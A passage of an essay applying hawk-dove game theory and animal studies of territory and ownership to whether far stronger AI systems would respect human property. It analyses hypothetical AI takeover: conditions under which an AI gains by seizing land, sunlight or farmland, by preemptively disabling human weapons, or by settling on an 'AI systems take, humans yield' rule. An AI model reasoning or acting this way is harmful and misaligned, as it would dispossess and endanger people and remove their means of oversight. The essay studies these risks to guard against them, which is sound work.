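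Desperate intruders may attack even when they will probably lose, in which case owners win most fights although nobody respects ownership. Kokko and colleagues think this may be true of the butterflies Kemp and Wiklund studied. The butterflies' contests always began immediately, as they would if every intruder was ready to fight and the stronger males had already become owners. If so, Kemp and Wiklund's results fit the model, but only as an example of its state of no respect.

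In other species, ownership seems to affect willingness to fight. In *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012) staged contests between tawny dragons, a territorial Australian lizard, and varied the animals' relative size and which of them was the resident. Residency best predicted which lizard started the fight. Size, residency and starting the fight all affected which one won. Kokko and colleagues cite similar results for two species of crayfish, in which owners begin most conflicts even when they are smaller.

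One proposed test is to measure the difference in fighting ability across many contests, then estimate how often owners win, and how often they attack first, when that difference is zero. Any remaining advantage would come from ownership rather than strength, though owners might still value the place more. Until biologists have such measurements for many species, the evidence supports a mixed answer. Strength and motivation clearly decide many contests, and a convention may prevent many others from starting.

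### Agents that learn without dying

This carries over only partly to AI systems, because peace in Kokko's model depends on animals dying. Floaters become cautious because challengers die and because dead owners leave vacancies. An AI that loses a fight might restore itself from a backup, which would make d close to zero. The threshold μ_F/d would then be very large, and the AI would do best to always challenge. Owners that never died would also leave no vacancies to wait for. Unclaimed resources could take the place of vacancies, since an AI that could easily find materials elsewhere would have less reason to fight over ours. But this would last only until others had claimed those resources too.

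Partial respect would also be much worse for humanity than for a species. In the worked example above, floaters challenge in only 10% of meetings, yet an owner still faces a challenge as often as owners die of background causes. The species survives whichever animal wins, whereas people could lose the only Earth they have.

Animals in the model can't tell how strong an opponent is, so they treat ownership as a rough sign of strength. An AI might not need that sign, because it could estimate directly what people can do. It would also know that we acquired the Earth before any AI existed to compete for it.

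Learning can also lead agents to a different rule from the one that evolution favours. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, simulated agents that repeatedly visit one another and play a version of the hawk-dove game. Nobody dies. Each agent keeps a score for every action, separately for when it is the host and when it is the visitor. It chooses actions in proportion to their scores, and after each meeting it updates the score of the action it took:

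new score = (1 − δ) × old score + payoff,

where δ is the rate at which it forgets.

When agents visited others at random and neither role had better payoffs, about half of the simulated populations learned the Bourgeois rule and half learned its reverse. When agents could also learn whom to visit, the reverse rule became by far the most common result. It remained common even when the payoffs somewhat favoured Bourgeois, and the pattern held for populations of 20 to 2,000 agents.

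If one host happens to give way more than the others, visitors do well there and return. They learn to be aggressive when visiting, and hosts learn that giving way is better than fighting them. Foley and colleagues compare the result to human customs between hosts and guests. The simulation shows that agents free to choose their targets may learn to seek out whoever yields, and people facing a much stronger AI might well be the ones who yield. It doesn't show that learning agents would hand over their territory, because being visited is less serious than being evicted.

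Agents that think about their choices may do better, depending on what they know about one another. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, Berger and De Silva (2021) modelled agents that occasionally review what others are doing and switch to whatever would now serve them best. A challenger can take an owner's resource, worth v, or leave it alone. If it takes the resource, the owner can yield and get nothing, or fight, which leaves each of them worse off by c on average. In a single meeting, the owner does better by yielding, so its threat to fight is not credible.

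Berger and De Silva then let challengers check an owner's reputation at a small loss to themselves. If the check reveals only what the owner did the last time someone took its property, most populations come to respect property, as long as this loss is small compared with the loss from fighting. Owners fight because a tough reputation keeps later challengers away. Eventually challengers stop checking and leave property alone.

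Respect collapses if challengers can find out exactly how often each owner fights. Owners then fight just often enough to make taking no better than leaving. That probability is v/(v + c), where v is what a challenger gains by taking without a fight and c is what it loses if the owner fights, so owners fight half the time if v and c are equal. Once all owners fight at this rate, checking reveals nothing useful, and challengers stop making the effort to check. A tough reputation then no longer deters anyone, so owners stop fighting and challengers take everything.

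Good information can have the opposite effect if owners remain different from one another. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, modelled animals whose aggressiveness varies with things like age and condition. Intruders that recognise aggressive owners evolve to avoid them, which favours aggression. Defence can then be worthwhile even if it never recovers anything. Suppose that an owner loses 5 units in each theft, whether or not it resists, and loses another 2 if it does resist. A passive owner that suffers ten thefts loses 50 units, while an aggressive owner whose reputation cuts the thefts to two loses only 14.

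This works without any convention about who was there first, and even if the owner can't save its property, but the owner has to be able to hurt the thief. An AI that could read people's intentions perfectly would see that many of them were willing to fight for what they have, but it would have no reason to be cautious if it knew they couldn't harm it.

Respect for possession may be unstable even between equally strong agents if one side owns far more than the other. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) describes a game in which equally strong agents can follow a strategy called Restraint With Retaliation, and respect for possession is stable only when their holdings are fairly similar. Assadi hopes that AI systems will accumulate property gradually under human law. At the start, people would own almost everything, which is when this model gives the least reason to expect respect.

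## Whether the rule would be possession or membership of a group

Agents that follow the Bourgeois rule settle who yields by who holds a thing, but they could instead settle it by what kind of agent each side is. "AI systems take and humans yield" would prevent fights just as well as "holders keep", since both sides could tell which of them was the AI system and would know what to expect. Assadi doubts that AI systems would settle on property rights for AI systems only, but the hawk-dove game doesn't rule it out.

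People already follow something like the opposite rule. Wei Dai pointed out that they take computing resources back from AI agents whenever they like, even if the agents are using them. People also own nearly everything, so an AI that leaves human property alone could be respecting possession or deferring to humans. Nobody could tell which until a person wanted something that an AI held.

### When one side does all the owning

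In Maynard Smith and Parker's game, each agent is the owner in some contests and the intruder in others. An agent that respects ownership gives up the resource as an intruder but keeps it as an owner. If people are always the owners and AI systems always the intruders, the AI systems never get the resource and gain only by avoiding fights. With V = 4 and C = 10, an AI system gets 0 if it leaves alone an owner who would fight, and an average of −3 if it attacks.

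If the rule were "AI systems take", the same AI would get 4 from every meeting. The table shows an AI's average payoff from peaceful meetings with people, depending on how much AI systems already hold of what both sides want.

| Share held by AI systems | "Holders keep" | "AI systems take" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| A tenth | 0.4 | 4 |
| Half | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 4 |

AI systems would therefore gain most from changing the rule while people own everything, and very little once they own most things themselves. But no single AI could make the change alone, because it would average −3 against owners who were sure to fight.

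Owners might not be so sure. Let p be the probability that an owner fights. An equally strong intruder who attacks averages (V − C)/2 against an owner who fights and gets V from one who doesn't. An intruder who holds back gets 0 from the first and an average of V/2 from the second. Attacking is better if

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V > (1 − p)V/2,

which simplifies to p < V/C. With V = 4 and C = 10, the intruder should attack unless owners fight more than 40% of the time. If they fight 30% of the time, attacking averages 1.9 and holding back 1.4. If they fight half the time, attacking averages 0.5 and holding back 1.

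In a single population whose members all play the same role, 40% is also the share of hawks at which the population settles, but with two separate groups it is a tipping point. Suppose people fight AI systems 35% of the time and AI systems fight people 45% of the time. Because people fight less than 40% of the time, AI systems do better by fighting, so they fight more. Because AI systems fight more than 40% of the time, people do better by yielding, so they yield more. Each change reinforces the other until AI systems always fight and people always yield. If the starting figures are swapped, people end up always fighting and AI systems always yielding. Only these two outcomes are stable.

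People playing for money behave much as this predicts. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010) had players adjust their choices continuously for two minutes at a time. When all the players were in one population, they settled close to the predicted mixture of hawks and doves. When the same people played in two separate populations, they moved clearly towards the outcome where one side takes and the other yields.

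If both groups start on the same side of the tipping point, the result depends on which of them adjusts faster. Suppose each fights the other half the time. With V = 4 and C = 10, fighting is worse than yielding by 0.5 for both, so both fight less often. The faster group drops below the 40% tipping point first, and the slower one then learns to attack it. If C is only 6, fighting is better by 0.5, so both fight more often, and the slower group eventually learns to yield to the faster one.

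In models of human groups, a minority often adjusts faster because more of its members' meetings are with outsiders. Theorists call this a Red King effect if the majority gains the advantage and a Red Queen effect if the minority does. Amadae and Watts (2022) explore both with simulated hawk-dove games in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*. AI systems would probably learn faster than people whatever their numbers, so when fights do great harm, they might be the ones that learn to yield. That would benefit people, but it assumes the AI systems learn by blind trial and error. A system that could foresee this outcome might refuse to yield.

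The rule "AI systems take" doesn't settle contests between two AI systems, so they would need another rule for those. If they used possession, they would respect each other's property but not people's, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. This combination is stable if C exceeds V and people expect to lose out, because each side then makes its best reply to the other in every kind of meeting. Critch might object that one rule for everybody is simpler than two, and that agents tend to converge on simple norms. But an AI could easily keep track of who was human, so following two rules would not be hard for it.

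### Red cards and blue cards

A meaningless label can become the basis of such a rule. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination* (Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis, 2002) describes an experiment run mostly with students at the University of Sydney. An instructor shuffled a pack of red and blue cards in front of everyone, and each person drew one. Players kept their colour for the whole session and could see their opponent's colour in each round. A hawk won 2 against a dove, two doves got 1 each and two hawks lost 2 each. In the notation used here, V is 2 and C is 6, so the tipping point is one third.

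In 16 sessions, groups of 16 to 26 people played this game for 32 rounds against changing opponents. One colour came to dominate the other in 15 sessions, after about 16 rounds on average. Blue dominated in nine of these and red in six. In meetings between the two colours, across all 32 rounds of those 15 sessions, players of the favoured colour fought 62% of the time, well above one third, and players of the other colour fought 26% of the time, which is below one third.

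The players then got a third option, which Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis call cooperating but which the players saw labelled only with a number. Two cooperators earned 3 each, but a hawk who met a cooperator earned 4 and the cooperator lost 1. In the last third of this game, two players of the disadvantaged colour both cooperated about 90% of the time. Two players of the favoured colour both cooperated only 4% of the time, and both played hawk half the time. Between the colours, 81% of meetings still ended with one side taking and the other yielding. The disadvantaged players, who had learned to give way, cooperated with each other but gained almost nothing from the favoured colour by doing so.

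The order of the games mattered a great deal. In eight other sessions with colours, the cooperative option was available from the start, and discrimination developed in only one of them during the first 32 rounds. Both sides cooperated in only 7% of meetings, so frequent cooperation doesn't explain the result. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis allow that the extra option may only have delayed discrimination. When they removed the option, one colour came to dominate in four of the eight sessions. This offers some support for Salib and Goldstein's idea of opening trade between people and AI systems, and suggests doing so before either side has got used to giving way.

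Chickens may do something similar. In one experiment, researchers marked some of the birds in a flock of domestic fowl, and the marked birds received more pecks than the others. *Discriminating by Tagging* presents a hawk-dove model prompted by this experiment. In the model, birds recognise the other type but not their own. There are two stable outcomes, and in each, one type suffers more attacks, whatever its share of the flock.

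### Possession against a label

Possession seems to influence people more than a colour does, at least when roles keep changing. In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020) had 474 people, mostly students at a university in Rome, play 30 rounds of the hawk-dove game in groups of six. In each round, two players competed for 50 tokens. The loser of a fight lost 100 tokens, and if both played dove, they shared the 50 but lost 10 each. The instructions never mentioned owners or property.

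Before each contest, something set one of the players apart. There were five versions:

- The computer gave the tokens to one player at random.
- The players moved sliders on a screen for a minute, and whoever positioned more of them correctly got the tokens.
- The players searched 25 squares for a hidden code, and the first to enter it got the tokens.
- The players searched for the code in the same way, but the winner got only a colour and nobody held the tokens.
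- The computer gave the players colours at random, and again nobody held the tokens.

Fabbri and colleagues plot how often players fought but don't list the figures, so the rates below are approximations for a typical player, based on their regression estimates. The "favoured player" is the one who held the tokens or had won the search. With random colours, it is the one whose colour had done better in the group's first ten rounds.

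| What set the favoured player apart | Favoured player fights | Other player fights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens earned by work | 73% | 32% |
| Tokens found in a search | 67% | 42% |
| Tokens received by luck | 57% | 36% |
| Colour won in a search | 61% | 31% |
| Colour received by luck | 54% | 52% |

Random colours produced no clear rule in 14 of the 15 groups that had them. Possession did produce one, and it always favoured the holder. Fabbri and colleagues found no tendency towards the anti-Bourgeois rule in any version where somebody held the tokens, although in theory it was just as likely. Merit helped too, even when it earned only a colour. Possession reduced conflict, but even when the holder had worked for the tokens, the other player fought about a third of the time.

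Colours settled contests in Sydney but not in Rome, perhaps partly because the groups in Rome were much smaller. The more interesting difference is that the Sydney players kept their colours, while those in Rome got new ones every round. A player who is always blue can learn what happens to blue players and get into the habit of taking or yielding. People and AI systems can't swap places from one day to the next, so in this respect they are more like the players in Sydney. Neither experiment gave the tokens to a member of the group that usually yielded, which would have shown whether players follow possession or group membership when the two conflict.

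The game in Rome was also symmetric, so the preference for holders must have come from the players. They may have been born with it or learned it from living under property law, and Fabbri and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the two. An AI wouldn't necessarily share this preference.

Outside the laboratory, people seem to consider both possession and group membership. For *Strangers' property*, Fabbri, Dari-Mattiacci and Rizzolli (2024) asked 575 villagers in Benin to decide in private how many of another person's ten tokens to take. The owner couldn't resist, and the experimenter on site didn't see what each villager took. On average, they took 3.55 tokens from someone in their own village and 4.66 from a stranger in another one. Even though C was effectively zero, they left strangers more than half of their tokens on average, but they respected a stranger's possession less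 than a neighbour's.

### Agents that choose their targets

In the simulation by Foley and colleagues, agents learned whom to visit. This favoured the anti-Bourgeois rule, under which hosts yield to visitors, because visitors kept returning to hosts who yielded. The payoffs also gave these hosts a reason to keep yielding. A hawk got 1 against a dove and 0 against another hawk, so if a dove got 0.2 against a hawk, a host who attracted hawks did better by yielding than by fighting.

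The simulated populations could end up in any of four states. In two, everyone follows the same rule, either the Bourgeois rule or its reverse. In the third, a single host always yields and everyone else visits it as a hawk. The fourth is a mixture, in which a few yielding hosts visit each other and the rest are hawks who visit only those hosts. If agents never made mistakes but gradually forgot what they had learned, they nearly always reached a mixture. When they sometimes acted at random, they more often all settled on one rule, usually the reverse rule. Foley and colleagues conclude that convention is probably not the main reason animals defend territories.

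The two states with a few popular hosts look most like the danger to people. Their members respond to which individuals yield, as well as to whether someone is at home. The model has no species or labels, but AI systems that learned this way could easily come to single out people as a group that yields. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) added differences in strength, and everyone visited the lowest-ranked agent.

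The result depends on the assumption that the simulated hosts can't turn anyone away. That assumption wouldn't hold for people who could keep AI systems off their computers and out of their buildings.

### Borders between species

People and AI systems would differ from each other far more than villagers in Benin do. Animals are a harder test, because many defend territories against other species. In *Competition and hybridization drive interspecific territoriality in birds*, Drury, Cowen and Grether (2020) report that in nearly a third of the perching bird species they studied, individuals defend territories against at least one other species.

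Drury and colleagues found that birds' defence of territory against other species is strongly associated with using the same resources in the breeding season and with interbreeding. *Response of forest Turtur doves to conspecific and congeneric songs* lists four explanations that biologists have proposed. Two species that want the same resources may divide the space between them, or only the dominant species may manage to keep the other out. They may be competing for mates because they can still interbreed. Or the birds may be wasting effort by attacking members of another species as if they were their own.

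All of these may sometimes be true. *Multiple routes to interspecific territoriality in sister species* (Cowen, Drury and Grether, 2020) concluded that some territoriality between species comes from misdirected aggression and some evolved as a response to competition. However, Drury told UPI (2020) that territorial aggression between species seems to evolve for the same reasons as aggression within a species. Only competition for resources has an obvious parallel with AI.

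Borders can help competing species live in the same region. In theory, the species that uses a shared resource more efficiently should drive the other out, but it may not be able to if the other can defend its own territory. Cowen and colleagues found that the breeding ranges of bird species which defend territories against each other and don't interbreed can overlap widely. This is probably the most encouraging finding in the bird research, since people would be less efficient than an AI at using almost anything it wanted.

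But a bird's defence of its territory shows that it is willing to fight, not that other species respect its claim. Researchers played recorded songs inside the territories of two neighbouring species of nightingale-thrush, *Catharus mexicanus* and *Catharus frantzii*, which lives higher up. According to *Testing the thermal physiology, habitat and competition hypotheses for elevational range limits*, only the lower species behaves territorially towards the other.

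Being there first doesn't guarantee continued access to a place. The review *Wintering Together* describes how migrant birds that establish winter territories shut out resident birds of other species. The residents lose access to the food there, though this doesn't prove that they survive or breed less well.

An animal does not necessarily get more space when another species recognises it as a rival. Some wood warblers mix notes from the song of Bonelli's warbler into their own. In *A test of the mechanistic process behind the convergent agonistic character displacement*, Bonelli's warblers were more likely to treat these mixed singers as competitors. Yet the mixed singers' territories overlapped with those of Bonelli's warblers by 24% on average, compared with 27% for wood warblers that sang normally, with no evidence of a real difference. Only ten birds sang the mixed song, so the study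 could easily have missed a small effect.

### When different values help

The bird studies suggest that respect for ownership depends on how far two agents want the same things. Let s be the share of a thing's value, V, that an intruder can get only by pushing the owner out. The prize in a fight is then sV, and respect for ownership can hold among equals if C > sV. Suppose V = 20 and C = 10. If the intruder could get 60% of the value without disturbing the owner, it would be fighting for only 8 and would do better to stay out. If it could get only 40% that way, it would be fighting for 12, and even a determined owner wouldn't deter it.

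Different values make s smaller only if they lead agents to use different things. Someone who wants to watch birds in a wood and someone who wants to pick its mushrooms can share it easily. A paperclip maker and a hospital have unrelated goals, but both may need the same electricity. Almost any large project uses energy, materials and space, so an AI with very strange goals could still want much of what people live on. It would be easier to live with if it preferred to work away from people, such as on the asteroids.

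Agents with the same values get along if they want the same state of the world, but not if each wants the same thing for itself. Two birds of the same species fight because both want the same food, nest sites and mates. Two conservationists who want to save the same forest have no reason to fight over it, because if either saves it, both get what they want.

An agent can also ruin something it doesn't want. A mine can poison a farm downstream even if the miner has no use for farmland. Cleaning up the water would be expensive, and the miner will do it only if the farmer or somebody else can make polluting more expensive. An AI with no interest in the oceans might similarly heat them as a side effect of running its factories. Here V is what the AI would save by not being careful.

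### Where the line runs

Agents that agree to respect possession still need to know where one holding ends and the next begins. Suppose two equally strong neighbours want the same 100 metres of shore, and fighting over all of it would harm each of them as much as losing 10 metres. Each could expect a fight to be worth 40 metres, so by Fearon's reasoning both would prefer to accept any border that gives each of them between 40 and 60. They have no obvious way to choose one. If a stream crosses the shore at 45 metres, it may well become the border just because both can see it. The neighbour with the smaller share would get 5 metres less than in an equal split, but would still be 5 metres better off than in a fight.

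A visible line also makes it harder to take land a little at a time. Without one, the larger neighbour could advance a metre, and the smaller would rather keep 44 metres than fight for an expected 40. The same would be true of the next metre and the one after. If the border is a stream, both know when somebody has crossed it, and there may be no natural place to stop beyond it. After a crossing, the smaller neighbour therefore has good reason to expect to end up with less than 40 metres, so it should fight at once. If the larger neighbour knows this, it will stay on its own side, because it has 55 metres and would expect only 40 from a fight.

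Marking land may change how people treat other kinds of property. In 2010 and 2011, the government of Benin chose 294 of 576 villages by lottery, surveyed their land, marked out the plots and registered who owned them. About ten years later, Fabbri and colleagues ran their token experiment in 16 of these villages and 16 that had lost the lottery. People in the villages with registered land took an average of 4.36 tokens from strangers and 3.34 from neighbours, compared with 4.96 and 3.76 in the other villages.

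A lottery had decided which villages got the reform, so the reform probably caused the difference. Besides marking boundaries, it gave people titles that they could defend in court, and the effect was clearest among those with higher incomes or homes near a paved road, who could reach a court more easily. Fabbri and colleagues could not single out one reason why the reform worked. The extra amount that people took from strangers was about the same with or without it, so clearer property rights improved the treatment of outsiders without putting them on equal terms.

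Skin, walls and land registries mark some human boundaries clearly. There are no similar lines around the air, the oceans or the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI could take a little more of these each year without reaching an obvious place to stop. "Build nothing closer than the Moon" would be a much better border than "leave people enough sunlight", because everyone could see at once if an AI had crossed it.

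## How large a gap in power a convention survives

A clear border deters a neighbour only if crossing it would be a bad gamble. In the hawk-dove game, both sides are equally likely to win a fight. But an AI that wanted the land or sunlight people depend on might be far stronger than they are, so we need to know how much stronger an intruder can be before it does better by attacking.

### When attacking becomes worthwhile

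Let p now be the probability that the intruder beats an owner who fights. The intruder gains V if it wins and loses C if it doesn't, so an attack is worth, on average,

pV − (1 − p)C.

Staying out is worth nothing. Attacking is therefore better if

p > C/(V + C).

With V = 4 and C = 10, the threshold is about 0.71, so an intruder that wins 70% of its fights should leave the owner alone, while one that wins 75% should attack. Respect for ownership can therefore survive a moderate gap in power.

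A convention can't survive a very large gap in power unless losing would be ruinous for the intruder. If the intruder's chance of winning, p, is 0.99, an attack is a bad idea only if the loss from defeat, C, is more than 99 times the value of the prize, V. For a prize worth 4, that means a loss of more than 396.

But an owner can hurt an intruder without beating it. People rarely pick up wasps, although a wasp would lose the fight. Let D be the damage an owner does to the intruder in any fight, whoever wins. The attack is then worth pV − (1 − p)C − D to the intruder. With V = 4, C = 10 and p = 0.99, the first two terms come to 3.86, so D has to be larger than 3.86 to deter the attack.

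| Intruder's chance of winning | C needed if D = 0 | D needed if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | none |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 36 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 396 | 3.86 |
| 99.9% | 3,996 | 3.99 |

As the intruder gets stronger, it loses less often, so the harm from losing (C) needed to deter it grows without limit. But if the owner can hurt the intruder whether it wins or loses, the damage needed (D) never rises above the value of the prize (V). Even an owner with no chance of winning can still be safe if it is sure to do more damage than the prize is worth to the intruder.

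People might manage this against an AI that had plenty of other places to go, because V would be small. If the AI was confined to the Earth, V would be much larger, but people could also reach its power stations and computers. The worst case is an AI that has spread far enough to be safe from human weapons and still has some use for the Earth.

An owner could also threaten to ruin the prize itself. This threat is weaker, because with p = 0.99 and C = 10 the owner would have to destroy more than 97% of the prize's value. People could wreck their factories before an AI took them, but they could do little to ruin iron ore or sunlight.

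The owner's ability to do damage must also survive a surprise attack. Soares argued that an AI would rather destroy people's ability to hurt it than live with the danger. Suppose that D = 10 and the AI could try to disable the owner's weapons before they did any harm. If the attempt would succeed more than 61% of the time, the average damage would fall below 3.86 and the AI should attack. A few weapons in known places might therefore deter an AI less than weaker weapons that it couldn't find.

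### Would the owner really fight?

All of this assumes that the owner fights back, but once an attack has begun, the owner often does better by yielding. With V = 4 and C = 10, an evenly matched owner averages −3 by fighting and gets 0 by yielding. If the intruder wins 99% of the time, the owner averages −9.86 by fighting. An intruder that expects the owner to work this out will ignore the owner's threats to fight.

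The Bourgeois rule avoids this problem in the basic game because both sides choose at the same moment. The owner expects the intruder to retreat, so it loses nothing by planning to fight. If the owner can first see what the intruder does, it may change its mind.

Suppose that the thing is worth V₀ to the owner, who would lose C₀ in a defeat. After an attack, fighting is better than yielding only if

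(1 − p)V₀ > pC₀.

If the two sides are evenly matched, the owner will fight only if the value it places on the thing (V₀) is greater than what it would lose in a defeat (C₀). But the intruder will attack unless its own loss in a defeat (C) is greater than the value it places on the thing (V). If both sides have the same stakes, these conditions can't both hold, because any fight harmful enough to deter the intruder is also harmful enough to make the owner give in. They can both hold only if the owner values the thing more than the intruder does, or has less to lose by fighting. An owner with a 1% chance of winning would have to value the thing at more than 99 times what it would lose in a defeat.

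People could be in that position if an AI threatened to kill them all. If they would die either way, losing would leave them no worse off than yielding, so C₀ is zero and they should fight however bad the odds. A demand for 1% of the world's farmland is different, because people could survive without it and might not survive a war. People's threat to fight is therefore most believable against an AI that wants everything at once, and much less believable against one that takes a little each year.

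The owner doesn't have to be certain to fight. Let f be the probability that it does, and suppose that the intruder gets the whole prize if it doesn't. The intruder should stay out if

f > V/[(1 − p)(V + C) + D].

With p = 0.99 and the usual V and C, an owner that can do 20 units of damage needs to fight about 20% of the time, one that can do 10 needs to fight 39% of the time, and one that can do 4 needs to fight 97% of the time. Doubts about whether the owner would retaliate matter much less if the retaliation would be devastating.

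### Claims that evolution made believable

Evolution can make an owner's threat believable by making it want the thing badly enough to fight. Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, model how this could happen. Some individuals are lucky enough to find a chance to produce something, such as a hare to hunt, and others try to take part of the catch. The two sides put efforts e₁ and e₂ into the dispute, and the producer keeps a share

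e₁/(e₁ + e₂).

An individual's evolutionary fitness is the logarithm of what it consumes, minus its effort. Its preferences can differ from its fitness because they multiply the value of consumption by a number v, which may depend on whether it is the producer or the interloper. Natural selection determines both values of v. In the stable outcome, producers value the catch more than interlopers do and put more effort into keeping it.

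By these formulas, the ratio of the producer's effort to the interloper's is the square root of v₁/v₂, where v₁ is how much the producer values the catch and v₂ is how much the interloper does. If the producer values the catch four times as much, it tries twice as hard and keeps two-thirds of it.

In a second version of the model, merely possessing something has the same effect, as long as possession makes the thing a little easier to keep. Neither version has an equilibrium like the anti-Bourgeois rule. Eswaran and Neary therefore see respect for property as hardwired behaviour rather than merely a convention.

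Some evidence from apes fits this. *Property in non-human primates* (Brosnan, 2011) reports that chimpanzees, like people, value things more once they have them. The effect seems to depend on the object, since apes are reluctant to swap food for other food of similar value but will often trade away toys and tools.

But wanting something more than a rival does doesn't make up for a large difference in strength. In Eswaran and Neary's contest, a unit of effort counts equally for both sides. If the interloper's effort counted for 100 times as much, a producer who valued the catch four times as highly as the interloper did would keep only a sixth of it. To keep half, the producer would have to value the catch 100 times as highly.

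Eswaran and Neary also argue that evolution wouldn't give animals a sense of owning things they had little chance of defending: "What cannot be enforced will not be claimed." If they are right, our attachment to property evolved in disputes between individuals of roughly similar strength. People may feel just as strongly about the Earth when they face an AI, but that feeling didn't evolve in disputes with a much stronger opponent, so the fact that it evolved is no evidence that acting on it would help.

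### Agents that can tie their own hands

An agent without such instincts could try to bind itself instead. A government might build weapons that retaliate automatically, and an AI might rewrite its own code so that it always defends its property. The agent would then have to show that it had really given up the choice, but not that fighting would be in its interest. An automatic system could also start a war by mistake.

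Intruders can make commitments too. Suppose an AI commits itself to taking a piece of land whatever its owner has threatened, and the owner commits itself to fighting for the land whatever the AI does. They will fight, even though both knew they might regret it. Either could avoid this by waiting to learn what the other has decided, but an agent that always waits can be exploited by one that doesn't. Greater intelligence won't necessarily remove this problem, because each side may have good reason to think the other will back down.

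If the two are equally strong, each averages −3 in this fight and both have reason to be careful. If the AI wins 99% of the time and the owner can do no extra damage, the AI averages 3.86 and the owner −9.86. Commitment then only hurts the owner, because it can make a threat believable but doesn't increase the damage the owner can do.

### Baboons that leave each other's females alone

Hamadryas baboons seem to respect possession even when the owner is lower in rank. A male keeps a small group of females, and Brosnan reports that other males don't try to mate with or claim them, although the groups meet every day.

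In 1974 Hans Kummer and his colleagues described experiments on how this respect arises. One male watched from a cage while another got to know a female who was new to both of them. She soon began following the second male around. When the researchers released the first male, he kept away from the pair. Later they swapped the males' roles and introduced a different female, and this time the previous owner kept away. Greater strength alone can't explain his earlier success, because a stronger male would have won both times.

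Sigg and Falett also found in 1985 that dominant male baboons respected lower-ranking males' possession of food, but not in pairs that included a female. Brosnan notes that being close to the food was enough for a baboon to count as its possessor, and that in some cases the memory of having had it may have been enough.

The difference between the sexes may be due to their teeth. *Discussion of Kummer's (1995) book on the hamadryas baboon*, a set of online notes, compares the males' canines to a nuclear deterrent and describes the females' as hardly more dangerous than a human's. A low-ranking male would probably lose to a dominant one but could still injure him badly, so D is large. A female could do much less damage. If this is the explanation, males' respect for another baboon depends more on its ability to injure them than on its rank. The experiments didn't test this directly, though,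 and males and females differ in many other ways.

Kummer had another explanation for the respect males show each other. In his experiments, a rival was more likely to leave a pair alone if the female preferred her present male. According to the notes on his book, Kummer thought the rival might simply have seen that an owner was more determined when his female wanted to be with him. Middle- and low-ranking rivals responded to her preference, but the two highest-ranking males did not.

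The same notes describe other limits. Males take females from each other during occasional fights between clans. A male's females also find new partners once he is too old to control them, by which time his canines are no longer sharp. When a baboon catches a small animal, an adult male usually steals it. Male baboons therefore leave their rivals in possession of a great deal, but mainly while those rivals are fit and conditions are calm.

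### Apes and children who could take everything

Respect is hard to tell from fear while the owner is present. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020), in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*, designed an experiment in which the owner couldn't fight back or hold on to its property.

The study tested eight chimpanzees and seven bonobos at Leipzig Zoo in 14 pairs, with one partner ranked above the other in each pair. The two apes were in separate rooms with an apparatus between them. Each used a stick to push two wrapped food pellets along clear tubes until they dropped onto trays. One ape's pellets were wrapped in red paper and the other's in blue, but either ape could pull any tray to its own side.

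Each pair had 16 trials. In half, both apes could reach the trays at the same time. In the other half, one ape had to wait 45 seconds while the other could take whatever it liked.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 14 pairs of four-year-olds, using gummy bears in boxes with coloured dots. The adults never told the children who owned the sweets.

| | Chimpanzees | Bonobos | Children |
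|---|---|---|---|
| Own items as a share of those taken, equal access | 54% | 42% | 93% |
| Own items as a share of those taken, one partner waiting | 50% | 49% | 94% |
| Trials in which the first to reach the trays took everything | 95% | 85% | 4% |

The apes paid no attention to who had worked for the food. An owner's rank made no detectable difference either, as one would expect if the owner couldn't do anything about the theft. When both apes could reach the trays, they ended up with equal amounts in 70% of trials for bonobos and 39% for chimpanzees, but when one had to wait, it usually got nothing.

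Children took something of their partner's in only 32 of 224 trials, and gave it back in 18 of those. About 60% of what they said about the task while collecting the sweets referred to ownership, such as "this one belongs to me", and they almost never mentioned fairness. Kanngiesser and colleagues conclude that respecting the property of someone who can't defend it is a distinctively human form of cooperation.

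The comparison wasn't perfectly equal. The children shared a room, so a child who stole could see the victim and hear any complaint. The experimenter was there too, although she turned her back. Four-year-olds have also had years of adults telling them not to take other people's things. The results show that children can learn to respect ownership when stealing would be easy, but not that they would do so if nobody could ever object. The sample was also small, and 15 other chimpanzees had dropped out or failed the training.

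Chimpanzees do sometimes respect possession when the owner is there. Brosnan cites observations of chimpanzees keeping hold of an item in front of the group's top-ranking male. She suggests reasons other than a norm. The owner of a carcass may be desperate to keep it, and the dominant animal may want to avoid a fight or stay on good terms with a useful grooming or mating partner. In Leipzig, the owner was behind a wall, so none of these reasons applied, and the chimpanzees did not respect possession.

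Biologists disagree about whether to call such behaviour ownership. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* defines ownership as respect for possession, which would include the baboons. Kanngiesser and colleagues reserve the word for mutually recognised norms that hold even when the owner is absent. People facing a very powerful AI would need something closer to the stricter definition, because their presence might make no more difference than that of the ape behind the wall.

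An AI trained on human writing would certainly know the children's rule. But the children apparently also wanted to follow it, or at least to avoid trouble. An AI that didn't care about people and had no trouble to fear would be in the same position as the apes.

### Attacks at eight to one

In 1999 the primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed that wild chimpanzees kill their neighbours when the groups are hostile and a party of attackers meets a victim it can overwhelm at little risk to itself. He called this the imbalance-of-power hypothesis. In the terms used here, p is close to 1 and D is close to 0, so even a small V is enough to motivate an attack.

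A survey published in 2014 found that attackers in killings between chimpanzee groups typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. Chimpanzees also seem to count before they act. When researchers in Uganda played recordings of a single unfamiliar male, parties with at least three males usually called back loudly and approached together, while parties with fewer males mostly stayed quiet.

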